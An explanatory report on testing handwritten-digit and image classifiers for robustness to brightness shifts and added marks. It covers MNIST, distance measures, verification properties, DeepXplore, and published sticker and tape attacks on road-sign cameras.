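# Testing Image Classifiers with Brightness Changes and Added Marks

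## Handwritten digits, image classifiers and small input changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Some changes too slight to mislead a person still make a classifier return a different label. Researchers therefore try to establish that no such failure exists for one picture and one kind of change. This property is called local robustness, and it means that the classifier gives the same label to every image in a stated set around one reference image. The usual teaching example is a handwritten 7 that should still be labeled 7 after someone brightens it or adds a stray dot.

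### The MNIST digits

The 7 comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun built it by the summer of 1994 from scans that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered. NIST took its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, who wrote less legibly. *The MNIST Database* explains that sensible conclusions should not depend on which digits are in which set. Burges, Cortes and LeCun therefore mixed the two groups into a new training set of 60,000 images and a new test set of 10,000, with no writer in both.

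The scans contained only pure black and pure white pixels. The three researchers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which left grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. They then centred the digit by its centre of mass in a field of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 for background to 255 for ink, and work on robustness commonly divides them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The MNIST page describes the background as white and the ink as black, as on paper. But image software normally shows higher numbers as lighter pixels, so the digits usually appear as white strokes on a black background. Under that convention, 0 is black, 1 is white, and raising the value of a background pixel adds ink.

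In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST digits back to their writers and found that high-school students wrote the first 5,001 test images and 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are very clean and account for few of the errors. A study that takes its reference images from the front of the test set therefore gets the harder handwriting, although the MNIST page lists the two groups in the opposite order. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed 50,000 test images that MNIST's creators had prepared but never distributed. A version of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, got 0.82% of the official test images wrong and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones, so published error rates on MNIST are probably a little low. Humans recognise essentially all of the digits, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*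 (2021).

### From 784 numbers to a label

A digit classifier is a function *f* that takes the 784 pixel values of an image *x* and returns ten scores, *f*₀(*x*) to *f*₉(*x*), one for each digit. The label is the digit with the largest score:

label(*x*) = the digit *i* for which *f*ᵢ(*x*) is largest.

If a classifier gives an image a score of 6.1 for 7, 4.8 for 1 and lower scores for the other eight digits, it labels the image 7. A changed version of the image keeps that label as long as 7 still has the highest score.

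The classifiers in this research are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very small example in which one step computes 2*x* + 1 and the next replaces a negative result with 0, so the whole network is max(0, 2*x* + 1). A network for MNIST does the same on a larger scale. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and, in the most common design, sets the negative ones to 0 (an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit). Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of the training images correctly. Many networks end with a softmax, which replaces each score *s*ᵢ with exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all ten digits. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in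 the same order, so a proof about the label can leave it out.

Researchers usually measure a classifier's quality by its test error, the share of the 10,000 test images that it labels incorrectly. The MNIST page lists 12.0% for a classifier that only computes weighted sums, 0.95% for the original LeNet-5 and 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks from 2012.

### Why nobody can write down what a 7 is

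Ordinary software can be correct in the sense that it matches a definition. Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program of his computed the factorial function, which was possible because mathematics defines factorials exactly. Albarghouthi points out that image recognition has no such definition, and that people train networks for the task because they cannot write one. For example, defining a 7 as a horizontal stroke with a slanting stroke running down from its right end would not account for the bar that many Europeans put across the slanting stroke, and it would include a 1 written with a long flag. The word "stroke" would also have to be defined in terms of 784 numbers. MNIST provides labels for only its own 70,000 images, while the number of possible images is 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Almost all of those look like static and have no correct label.

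People can state part of what they want a network to do. A robustness property takes an image whose label nobody disputes and requires the same label for a set of altered versions. Whoever writes the property has to judge that the alterations don't change the digit, which is far easier than defining the digit. Albarghouthi gives other partial properties. For example, a network that describes a scene must not put A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A. Researchers have studied robustness most because it makes sense for almost any classifier.

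A classifier can be robust without being useful. For example, a program that labels every image a 7 never changes its answer. Robustness figures therefore usually count an image as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under every permitted change.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in the subject grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how easily a good network can be made to misclassify images. They took an image that the network classified correctly and ran an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and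 Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, unlike accidental damage from a smudge or a bad scan. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the phenomenon to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable.

### Three distances

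Any claim about small changes needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in widest use. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, in other words the ordinary straight-line distance. L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed at all, by however much. Take an "image" of only two pixels, *c* = (0, 0.8), and two altered versions of it:

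| Altered image | Change to each pixel | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | +0.3 and −0.4 | 0.4 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | +0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | √0.25 = 0.5 | 1 |

Both versions are equally far from *c* in L2. By L-infinity (0.3, 0.4) is the nearer one, and by L0 it is (0.5, 0.8).

The L-infinity and L2 distances differ more when more pixels change. A change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit has an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, because the square root of 784 is 28. Papers also use different units. On the 0-to-255 scale, the same change has an L-infinity distance of 25.5. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 distance by 28 to report a typical change per pixel.

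None of the three distances closely matches how people see. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they leave the search for a better one to later work. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls relying on any single distance inadequate. The survey also describes measuring changes that have a plain meaning, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, by a single number, the angle or the amount, instead of a distance between pixels.

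### Testing and verification

Testing a classifier's robustness by repeatedly adding random noise to a digit can give badly misleading results, as Szegedy and colleagues' figures show. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, made no errors on its training images, even after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. Crafted changes that averaged only 0.058 per pixel, an L2 distance of about 1.6, made the network misclassify every image. In another comparison, they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, yet about half were still classified correctly. The images that cause errors fill so little of the space around the original that random sampling almost never finds one.

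A directed search, or attack, finds adversarial examples much better than sampling does, because it uses the network's own calculations to move the image towards a wrong label. But a failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one for each distance measure, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on networks with this defence.

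Verification covers every image in the set, but there are too many to try one at a time. Even if each pixel may change by at most one grey level out of 255, a single digit has at least 2⁷⁸⁴ altered versions, about 10²³⁶. A verifier is a program that analyses the whole set at once. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, whose value *x* can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a classifier scores the label 7 as *x* + 0.2 and the label 1 as *x*. Testing *x* = 0, 0.5 and 1 would give the label 7 each time but leave the other values unchecked. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 0.2 for every *x*, so the label is always 7.

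A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, counterexample found, or undecided. The subtraction just given yields "proved". If the score for 1 were 1.5*x* instead, it would exceed *x* + 0.2 whenever *x* is above 0.4, and the verifier could return *x* = 0.9 as a counterexample, with scores of 1.1 for 7 and 1.35 for 1. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on the image. A verifier can return "undecided" even when the property is true. For example, if the scores are again *x* + 0.2 and *x*, but the verifier tracks each score's range separately, it finds 0.2 to 1.2 for 7 and 0 to 1 for 1. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier cannot rule out an image on which 1 scores higher than 7, although no such image exists.

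Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the standard terms "incomplete" and "complete" for these two kinds of verifier. An incomplete verifier checks a set of outputs somewhat larger than the real one, which is often faster but leaves some images undecided. A complete verifier uses the exact set and will settle every case if it has enough time. Their verifier is complete. It turns the network into linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. In a timing test on an MNIST network, it averaged 3.5 seconds per image. In practice, a complete verifier also needs a time limit (theirs was normally 1,200 seconds per image), and an image that exceeds the limit counts as undecided.

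Tjeng and colleagues tested one digit classifier with changes of at most 0.1 in L-infinity distance. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. This is hard to reconcile with *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a property-writing language called Vehicle, which shows a 0 that a network reads as a 5 after a small change and includes the claim that the experiment works on any network, however accurate. For a fixed size of change, it does not work on every image. The tutorial's own sample run produces proofs for two images at an L-infinity distance of 0.005, a little over one grey level. Each proof takes nine queries, which matches the number of wrong digits.

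When a verifier leaves some images undecided, its results give only a lower and an upper bound on how many images the classifier is robust on. If it proves the property for 80 out of 100 images, finds counterexamples for 5 and leaves 15 undecided, the classifier is robust on at least 80 images and at most 95.

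## How the property is written and which images it covers

Albarghouthi introduces robustness with a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a brighter copy of it, and a copy with a dot in the top left corner, "perhaps a drip of ink". A verifier can check that a classifier labels all three as 7 only after someone specifies exactly which altered images count and what the classifier must return for them.

### The parts of a property

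The book writes a property as a condition on the input, a run of the network and a condition on the output:

{ precondition } *r* ← *f*(*x*) { postcondition }

Here *r* is the list of scores that the network *f* returns for the image *x*. The line means that whenever *x* satisfies the precondition, *r* satisfies the postcondition. The notation follows Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving facts about ordinary programs.

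For the 7, with *c* as the reference image, the book's property is:

{ |*x* − *c*| ≤ 0.1 } *r*₁ ← *f*(*x*), *r*₂ ← *f*(*c*) { class(*r*₁) = class(*r*₂) }

The function "class" turns the scores into a label. The property holds if, whenever every pixel in an image is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in *c*, the classifier gives that image the same label it gives *c*.

A counterexample is an input that makes the precondition true and the postcondition false. Albarghouthi gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input *x* and returns the result *r*, with the precondition *x* ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition *r* ≤ 1. The input 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1. The input 5 gives 6, which also exceeds 1, but it is not a counterexample because it doesn't meet the precondition. Likewise, a robustness property places no requirement on images outside its perturbation set. If a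 typing error produces a precondition that no image can meet, such as one requiring a pixel to be both above 0.3 and below 0.2, the property is true of every network and a verifier will report it as proved.

The precondition also has to name a reference image. CAISAR's *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset* is a manual page for a program that passes one specification to several verifiers. It starts from a more general formula, which requires any two images within the size limit of each other to get the same label. If that applied to every possible image, only a classifier that always gives the same answer could satisfy it. For example, a 7 can be turned into a 1 in ten steps by moving each pixel a tenth of the way each time. No step changes a pixel by more than 0.1, so with a size limit of 0.1, the 7 and the 1 would need the same label. The manual therefore requires one of the two images to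 come from the dataset, and the verifier checks the property around each dataset image in turn.

### How a verifier receives it

Most verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, a text format also used in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the competition treats each VNN-LIB file as the description of a counterexample. For the image of a 7, the file gives the permitted range of every pixel and requires at least one of the nine wrong digits to score at least as high as 7. If the verifier shows that no image fits this description, it has proved the property.

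Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, criticise this arrangement because the writer has to reverse the property by hand. They also point out that one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Lower and upper limits for 784 pixels alone make 1,568 conditions. It is also easy to mishandle ties when reversing the property. The opposite of "7 scores higher than 1" is "1 scores at least as high as 7". If the writer puts "1 scores higher than 7" instead, ties count as successes.

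The book's formula applies the network to both *x* and *c*, but version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Writers could already work around it easily for local robustness. Since *c* never changes, they could run the network on *c* once and put the resulting label into the file.

### The original prediction or the true label

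In a later chapter, Albarghouthi runs the network only on *x* and changes the postcondition to class(*r*) = *y*, where *y* is the true label of the reference image *c*. The earlier version instead compares the classifier's answer for *x* with its answer for *c*.

The two versions can differ when the classifier misclassifies the reference image. Suppose *c* is a 7, and the classifier labels it and every altered version 1. The original-prediction version holds because the label never changes. The true-label version fails because *c* is at distance 0 from itself and is therefore a counterexample. In general, the true-label version holds exactly when the classifier labels *c* correctly and the original-prediction version also holds.

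This affects the figures researchers can report. A classifier that gets 1% of the test images wrong can satisfy the true-label version on at most 99% of them, but could satisfy the other version on all of them. The program that always answers 7 satisfies the true-label version only on the 7s, about a tenth of the set.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, argue against using the true label in the robustness property during training. They consider a training method that adds a penalty for breaking this property to the usual penalty for wrong answers, with a weight on each. If the robustness penalty uses the true label, it also penalizes a network that gives the same wrong answer for an image and its altered versions, so the two weights no longer control accuracy and robustness separately. They therefore recommend comparing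 with the network's current output. Their argument is convincing for training, but a reported success rate still needs the true label, because otherwise the program that always answers 7 would get a perfect result.

Authors do not always distinguish between the versions. The CAISAR manual gives a formula that requires the same label for *x* and its altered version, but its code checks the altered version against the dataset's label. The example run covers 100 test images and returns one verdict, "Invalid", which the manual explains as a lack of robustness on at least one image. Under the property in the code, one misclassified image would produce that verdict even with a size limit of 0. The Vehicle tutorial, *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, also uses the dataset's label, but its program returns a separate verdict for each image, so a user can set aside the misclassified ones.

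### When the true label changes

A third version compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that this agrees with the original-prediction version if the classifier labels the original image correctly and no permitted change alters what the image shows. Only the second condition is needed for it to agree with the version that uses the original's true label. The researchers prefer to use the altered image's label because a disagreement with that label is always a real mistake.

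For handwritten digits, it is seldom practical to measure a classifier's errors against the true labels of altered images because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains, altered images usually come without labels. The writer of the property therefore has to choose changes that don't alter which digit the image shows, and then use the original image's label.

If the property permits changes that alter the correct label, even a perfect classifier fails it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s, where the correct label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Flipping one of those positions in any string changes the correct label. A classifier that labels every string correctly therefore changes its answer after the flip, and fails a property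 that requires the original label. For an image of a 7, the equivalent mistake would be to permit changes large enough to erase the horizontal stroke.

### Requiring similar scores

Some definitions of robustness don't mention labels. Cordeiro and colleagues call a network robust around an image if a small change to the image changes the network's output by at most a small amount δ. Casadio and colleagues call this "standard robustness" and use "classification robustness" for the version that requires the network to predict the true label.

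Small movements in the scores can still change the label. Suppose the earlier image, which scores 6.1 for 7 and 4.8 for 1, has much lower scores for every other label. If no score may move by more than 0.5, the worst case is 5.6 against 5.3, and the label stays 7. If the scores may move by 0.7, the worst case is 5.4 against 5.5, and the label becomes 1. In general, the label cannot change if the top score leads every other score by more than twice the permitted movement.

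The choice of postcondition made a large difference in Casadio and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits, and penalised it when its output changed too much relative to the change in its input. The verifier Marabou showed that the network had standard robustness on 100% of the test images but classification robustness on only 34%. For a similar network trained on traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Misclassified images account for some of the gap, since they can have standard robustness but not classification robustness. Images whose top two scores are close together can account for more of it. Readers therefore need to know the postcondition to interpret a percentage of "robust" images.

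The rest of this report uses the label versions, and it distinguishes between them where a misread image would matter.

### What "every pixel within 0.1" covers

The precondition |*x* − *c*| ≤ 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 independently of the others, so one may rise by 0.1 while its neighbour falls by 0.1 and a third stays the same. Albarghouthi informally describes this as a change of brightness, but turning up a picture's brightness raises every pixel by the same amount. Albarghouthi acknowledges the independence in the book's later chapter, where the illustration is a grainy 7 in which each pixel has changed by a random amount of up to 0.2.

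A simplified digit shows how much larger this set is. Suppose the 7 consists of 100 pure white pixels on 684 pure black ones. A limit of 0.1 lets each pixel move by up to 25 whole grey levels. Shifting the brightness of the whole image up or down by at most 25 levels gives 51 images, including the original. If the pixels move independently, each has 26 possible values, from 0 to 25 for a black pixel and from 230 to 255 for a white one. That makes 26⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹. They include 7s with speckled backgrounds, with a faint checkerboard over them, or with a dim grey 1 behind the strokes.

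The larger set includes all 51 brightness shifts, so a proof for the larger set also covers brightness shifts of up to 0.1. However, a counterexample from the larger set may be a speckled 7, which does not show whether a brightness shift alone can change the label. To cover only brightness shifts, the precondition would need a single number *b* that applies to every pixel.

The book's formula covers the brightened 7, if the brightening is no more than 0.1, along with a vast number of images that nobody would call brightened. It does not cover the dotted 7 from the same figure, because a white dot on a black background changes at least one pixel from 0 to 1, which is ten times the limit.

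The formula also allows a black pixel to go down to −0.1 and a white one up to 1.1, so a verifier could return a counterexample that is not a valid image. Both the Vehicle tutorial and the CAISAR manual prevent this by requiring every altered pixel to lie between 0 and 1. On the simplified digit, black pixels can then range from 0 to 0.1 and white ones from 0.9 to 1.

Even then, an MNIST file could not store most of the images in the set, because it holds only whole grey levels. A limit of 0.003 is less than one grey level, so the only storable image in the set is the reference image itself. A verifier may still find a counterexample with values between grey levels, but rounding it to whole levels would turn it back into the reference image. Verifiers also often treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network in use rounds its numbers. Roy and colleagues add a number-type declaration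 to the property file, so the writer can specify which arithmetic the proof should cover.

### The distances on a simplified 7

Most robustness properties use a distance between images to limit how much an image can change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the neighbourhood of an image as all the images within a chosen distance of it. Besides L-infinity, L2 and L0, the survey lists L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes.

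These distances are easy to calculate for the simplified 7, which has 100 white and 684 black pixels. Brightening it by 0.1 raises the 684 black pixels to 0.1, while clipping keeps the white ones at 1, so the L2 distance is √(684 × 0.1²), or about 2.62. A white dot covering one background pixel changes that pixel by 1, so every distance is 1. A dot of 3 by 3 pixels changes nine pixels by 1, so its L2 distance is √9 = 3. The table also includes three images that show no digit.

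| Altered image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.62 | 684 | 68.4 |
| One-pixel white dot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 white dot | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Every pixel grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 14 | 784 | 392 |
| Every pixel black | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Every pixel white | 1 | 26.2 | 684 | 684 |

An L-infinity limit suits brightening but is useless for dots. Allowing even a one-pixel white dot requires a limit of 1, which also allows every possible image. Albarghouthi illustrates this with the all-black and all-white images, which nobody could read as a 7.

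Once the limit reaches 0.5, no classifier can satisfy the true-label version for both 7s and 1s. Every image is within 0.5 of the same uniform grey image, so the perturbation sets of every 7 and every 1 contain it, and a classifier cannot label it both 7 and 1. Gourdeau and colleagues describe the same effect more generally, noting that as the limit grows, the property eventually requires the same answer for every possible input. The CAISAR example sets its limit at 0.375, although the manual describes the result as a failure under a 1% perturbation. At 0.375, a white stroke may fade to 0.625 while the black background rises to 0.375, leaving a quarter of the original contrast.

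For the dot, Albarghouthi suggests an L2 limit of 1, which allows only a few pixels to change a lot. It covers one pixel changing from black to white, or four pixels each changing by 0.5, but not a solid dot of 2 by 2 pixels, which has an L2 distance of 2. The set also contains many images without a dot, since every pixel of the simplified 7 can change by about 0.036 at once. Brightening stays within the limit only up to 1/√684, or about 0.038, which allows nine whole grey levels.

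Raising the L2 limit to 2.62 would admit the full brightening of 0.1, but also a complete switch between black and white in any six pixels, wherever they are. Six new white pixels could form a small mark, and six erased ones could cut through a thin stroke. One L2 limit can therefore include both a brightened 7 and a dotted 7, but the writer cannot set the permitted brightening and dot size separately.

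L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it describes dots well. A limit of 9 allows the 3 by 3 dot, but also nine separate specks or nine erased pixels of the stroke. It excludes even the faintest brightening of the simplified 7, which changes 684 pixels. A limit of 684 would allow the brightening, but also the all-black image, which differs from the 7 in only 100 pixels.

### Passing one test and failing the other

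Brightening an image and adding dots to it produce very different sets of images, so a classifier can be robust to one change and not to the other, as two very simple classifiers prove.

Classifier A takes a two-pixel image. Its score for 7 is the value of the first pixel and its score for 1 is the value of the second, so A picks the label of the brighter pixel. The reference image is (0.6, 0.5), which A labels 7. A brightness shift of *b* changes it to (0.6 + *b*, 0.5 + *b*). If *b* is between −0.1 and 0.1, both values stay between 0 and 1 without clipping, and the first pixel remains 0.1 brighter than the second. A is therefore robust to these shifts. But adding a white dot to the second pixel changes the reference image to (0.6, 1), which A labels 1.

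Classifier B adds up the 784 pixel values of a full digit and returns 8 if the total exceeds 110 and 7 otherwise. The simplified 7 has a total of 100, so B labels it correctly. A one-pixel white dot anywhere on the image raises the total to at most 101, and a 3 by 3 dot raises it to at most 109, so the label stays 7 in both cases. A brightness shift of 0.1 adds 68.4, which raises the total to 168.4, and B returns 8. Any upward shift of more than 10/684, about 0.015, changes the label, so B first fails at a shift of four grey levels.

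A is robust to the brightness shifts but not to the dot, and the opposite is true of B. Neither property implies the other, so each needs its own check. Both classifiers only compare weighted sums, so this separation does not depend on any odd behaviour of large networks. A uses the difference between two pixels, which stays the same when the same amount is added to both, but one extreme pixel can reverse it. B uses a total, which changes little when one pixel is extreme but changes much more when hundreds of pixels each shift slightly in the same direction.

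Classifier A also fails the book's "brightness" property. The image (0.54, 0.56) has both pixels within 0.1 of the reference image, and A labels it 1. A verifier using |*x* − *c*| ≤ 0.1 could correctly return this image as a counterexample, even though no brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes A's label.

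## Why brightness changes and added marks are chosen as tests

An image of a 7 can change in countless ways and still show a 7, so testers have to pick a few. They choose brightness shifts and added marks for four main reasons, each of which has limits: they already know the right answer for the altered image, both changes occur in ordinary camera use, a few numbers describe each change, and the two affect the pixels in very different ways.

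### Knowing the right answer without a new label

To test a program, someone has to know what it should return. Software engineers call the source of that answer an oracle, and many programs don't have one. For example, few people could tell whether a program that computes sines should return 0.644 for an input of 0.7. But sin(*x*) always equals sin(π − *x*), so a tester can run the program on both 0.7 and π − 0.7 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the tester has found a bug without knowing the correct value. This method, called metamorphic testing, dates from the late 1990s. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks for that effect in the program's output.

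To test a digit classifier, the tester brightens an image of a 7 and checks that the classifier's label stays the same. If the tester makes 50 brightened copies of each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, nobody has to label the 500,000 new images. The original-prediction version of local robustness works the same way and has the same main weakness. A program can pass by always giving the same answer, as with the sine program that always returns 0 and the classifier that always answers 7. The true-label version avoids this problem.

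Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe distance limits as a form of "label propagation", in which any image close enough to a labeled one is given the same label. They add that this labels only a small fraction of possible images and that the rest are hard to evaluate automatically.

The method only works if the altered image still shows the same digit. This is easy to ensure for brightness changes. Raising the simplified 7 by *b* reduces the contrast between ink and background to 1 − *b*. At *b* = 0.3 the digit is still easy to read, and at *b* = 1 the image is blank white. Marks are harder because their position matters. A short stroke on the left of a 3 can turn it into an 8, and one at the top of a 1 can turn it into a 7, while the same stroke in a corner does not change the digit. A property about marks therefore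 has to limit both their position and their size, or someone has to look at the altered images.

### DeepXplore

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) avoided labeling in another way, by giving the same altered image to several networks trained for the same task and looking for disagreements. If two networks return 7 and another returns 1, at least one is wrong. Programmers had long tested C compilers this way and called it differential testing. Pei and colleagues argue that differential testing allows large, visible changes, whereas tests based on adversarial examples must keep to tiny changes unless a person checks each image.

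Their search starts from a seed image that all the networks label alike. It picks one network at random and then adjusts the image in small steps to increase this quantity:

(the other networks' scores for the original label) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for that label) + λ₂ × (the output of one inactive neuron)

The first two terms favor changes that move the chosen network away from the original label while keeping the others on it. The last term favors changes that activate neurons earlier test images did not. Pei and colleagues call the share of neurons activated so far "neuron coverage", by analogy with the share of a program's code that a set of tests has run. At each step, the program calculates which pixel changes would increase the quantity fastest, restricts them to a permitted kind, and applies them. It repeats this until the networks disagree.

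For images, there are three permitted kinds of change:

| Constraint | What may change | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Every pixel, up or down by the same amount | Stronger or weaker light |
| One rectangle | Only the pixels inside one small rectangle, anywhere in the image | Something blocking part of the camera's view |
| Several tiny patches | Only the pixels inside the patches, and only downwards | Dirt on the lens |

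The lighting constraint is the brightness shift described in earlier sections. On white-on-black digits, the dirt constraint can erase parts of a stroke but cannot mark the background, which is already at 0. Only the single rectangle can add a mark there.

Pei and colleagues ran the search on three LeNet digit networks, using 2,000 seed images from the MNIST test set. They report 1,073 inputs that caused disagreement for LeNet-1, 1,968 for LeNet-4 and 827 for LeNet-5. The networks were 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96% accurate, respectively, on unaltered test images. So networks that misread fewer than 2% of ordinary digits could be made to disagree on altered versions of a large share of them.

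These counts come only from the lighting constraint, since Pei and colleagues used the other two constraints only for example pictures. The counts are weak evidence of how often a change of light would cause a mistake, because the team chose the step size and other settings to find as many disagreements as possible while raising neuron coverage. The published algorithm also puts no limit on the total change in brightness. In a related MNIST experiment, the altered images had an average L1 distance of 171 to 283 from their seeds. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is an average change of about 0.22 to 0.36 per pixel, well above the 0.1 in Albarghouthi's property.

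The counts don't follow accuracy either. LeNet-4 has more than twice as many as LeNet-5, although their accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of such inputs is a poor measure of a test's quality, because many of them can have the same cause.

A disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong, and the method misses any mistake all the networks share. It works poorly on nearly identical networks. When Pei and colleagues compared two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

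They applied the same search to networks that steer a car from camera images. One network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker version it turned right, into the guardrail.

### Changes in light

Unlike digits on a screen, road signs and cameras get dirty. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists lighting, weather, and debris on the camera or the sign among the conditions that a road-sign classifier must handle.

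Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how brightness affects the accuracy of image classifiers. They took 50,000 labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection and made 24 versions of each, multiplying all the colour values in each version by a fixed factor and clipping the results. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly labeled 85.75% of the originals, 80.57% at 1.5 times the original brightness, 71.64% at double and 53.92% at 2.9 times. At half brightness, it labeled 79.99% correctly. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, fell from 71.61% to 28.52% at the highest setting.

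The starting accuracy figures are probably too high. ResNet50 normally classifies about 76% of unfamiliar ImageNet photographs correctly, so the sample may have included images from its training set. At 2.9 times the original brightness, every colour value above 87 out of 255 becomes 255, which must leave large parts of many photographs blank. Some of those would be hard for people to recognise too. The losses in accuracy at 1.5 times the original brightness are better evidence that ordinary changes in light cause errors.

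Hu and colleagues multiplied the pixel values, while a brightness shift adds the same amount to each. Multiplying is usually closer to what happens when more light falls on a scene, because light surfaces then brighten more than dark ones. Adding is more like haze or glare. A network that passes one of these tests could still fail the other.

### Stickers and tape on road signs

The best-known physical evidence for added marks comes from Eykholt and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign from any distance or angle. They designed the stickers using photographs of stop signs taken under varied conditions and artificially cropped and brightened copies. An optimiser first searched the whole sign for the areas where changes had the most effect. It then computed a pattern for those areas that would fool the classifier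 across the varied images and that a printer could reproduce.

The first classifier was 91% accurate on its test set of US signs, and it read the sign correctly in every baseline image, where the sign had no stickers. With stickers added, it read the sign as the speed limit in every still photograph, across 15 combinations of distance and angle. In video filmed from a moving car, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, which was 95.7% accurate, gave the intended wrong answer in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

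Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers and had full access to their workings. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With partly random crops, the first classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 70% of cases and any wrong answer in 90%. The second gave the intended wrong answer in 60% of cases and any wrong answer in 100%.

Before a car can read a sign, a detector has to find it in the whole scene. A reply to Eykholt and colleagues gives its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They answered that their experiment was not meant to cover detectors, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled one. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the marks from the sign to the camera, using a sticker covered in dots. This is closer to dirt on a lens, and an attacker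 doesn't have to touch each object.

Commercial systems gave more mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, using specially printed speed limit signs. The security company McAfee succeeded with a much simpler mark in a test published as *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, McAfee's researchers first fooled a classifier of their own, then tried four stickers on a speed limit sign in front of a Mobileye camera, and eventually needed only one strip of black tape. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* explains that the tape lengthened the middle line of the 3 in "35". The cameras in two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85, and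 the cruise control began to speed up.

This case also tests the assumption that people still read the same digit. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* reports that McAfee looked for changes that would leave the sign easy for people to read as 35. Mobileye replied that a human could have misread it too. The objection has some merit because a longer middle line makes a 3 look more like an 8, but only a trial with drivers could settle it. Mobileye also told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handle such signs. But Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to the two companies.

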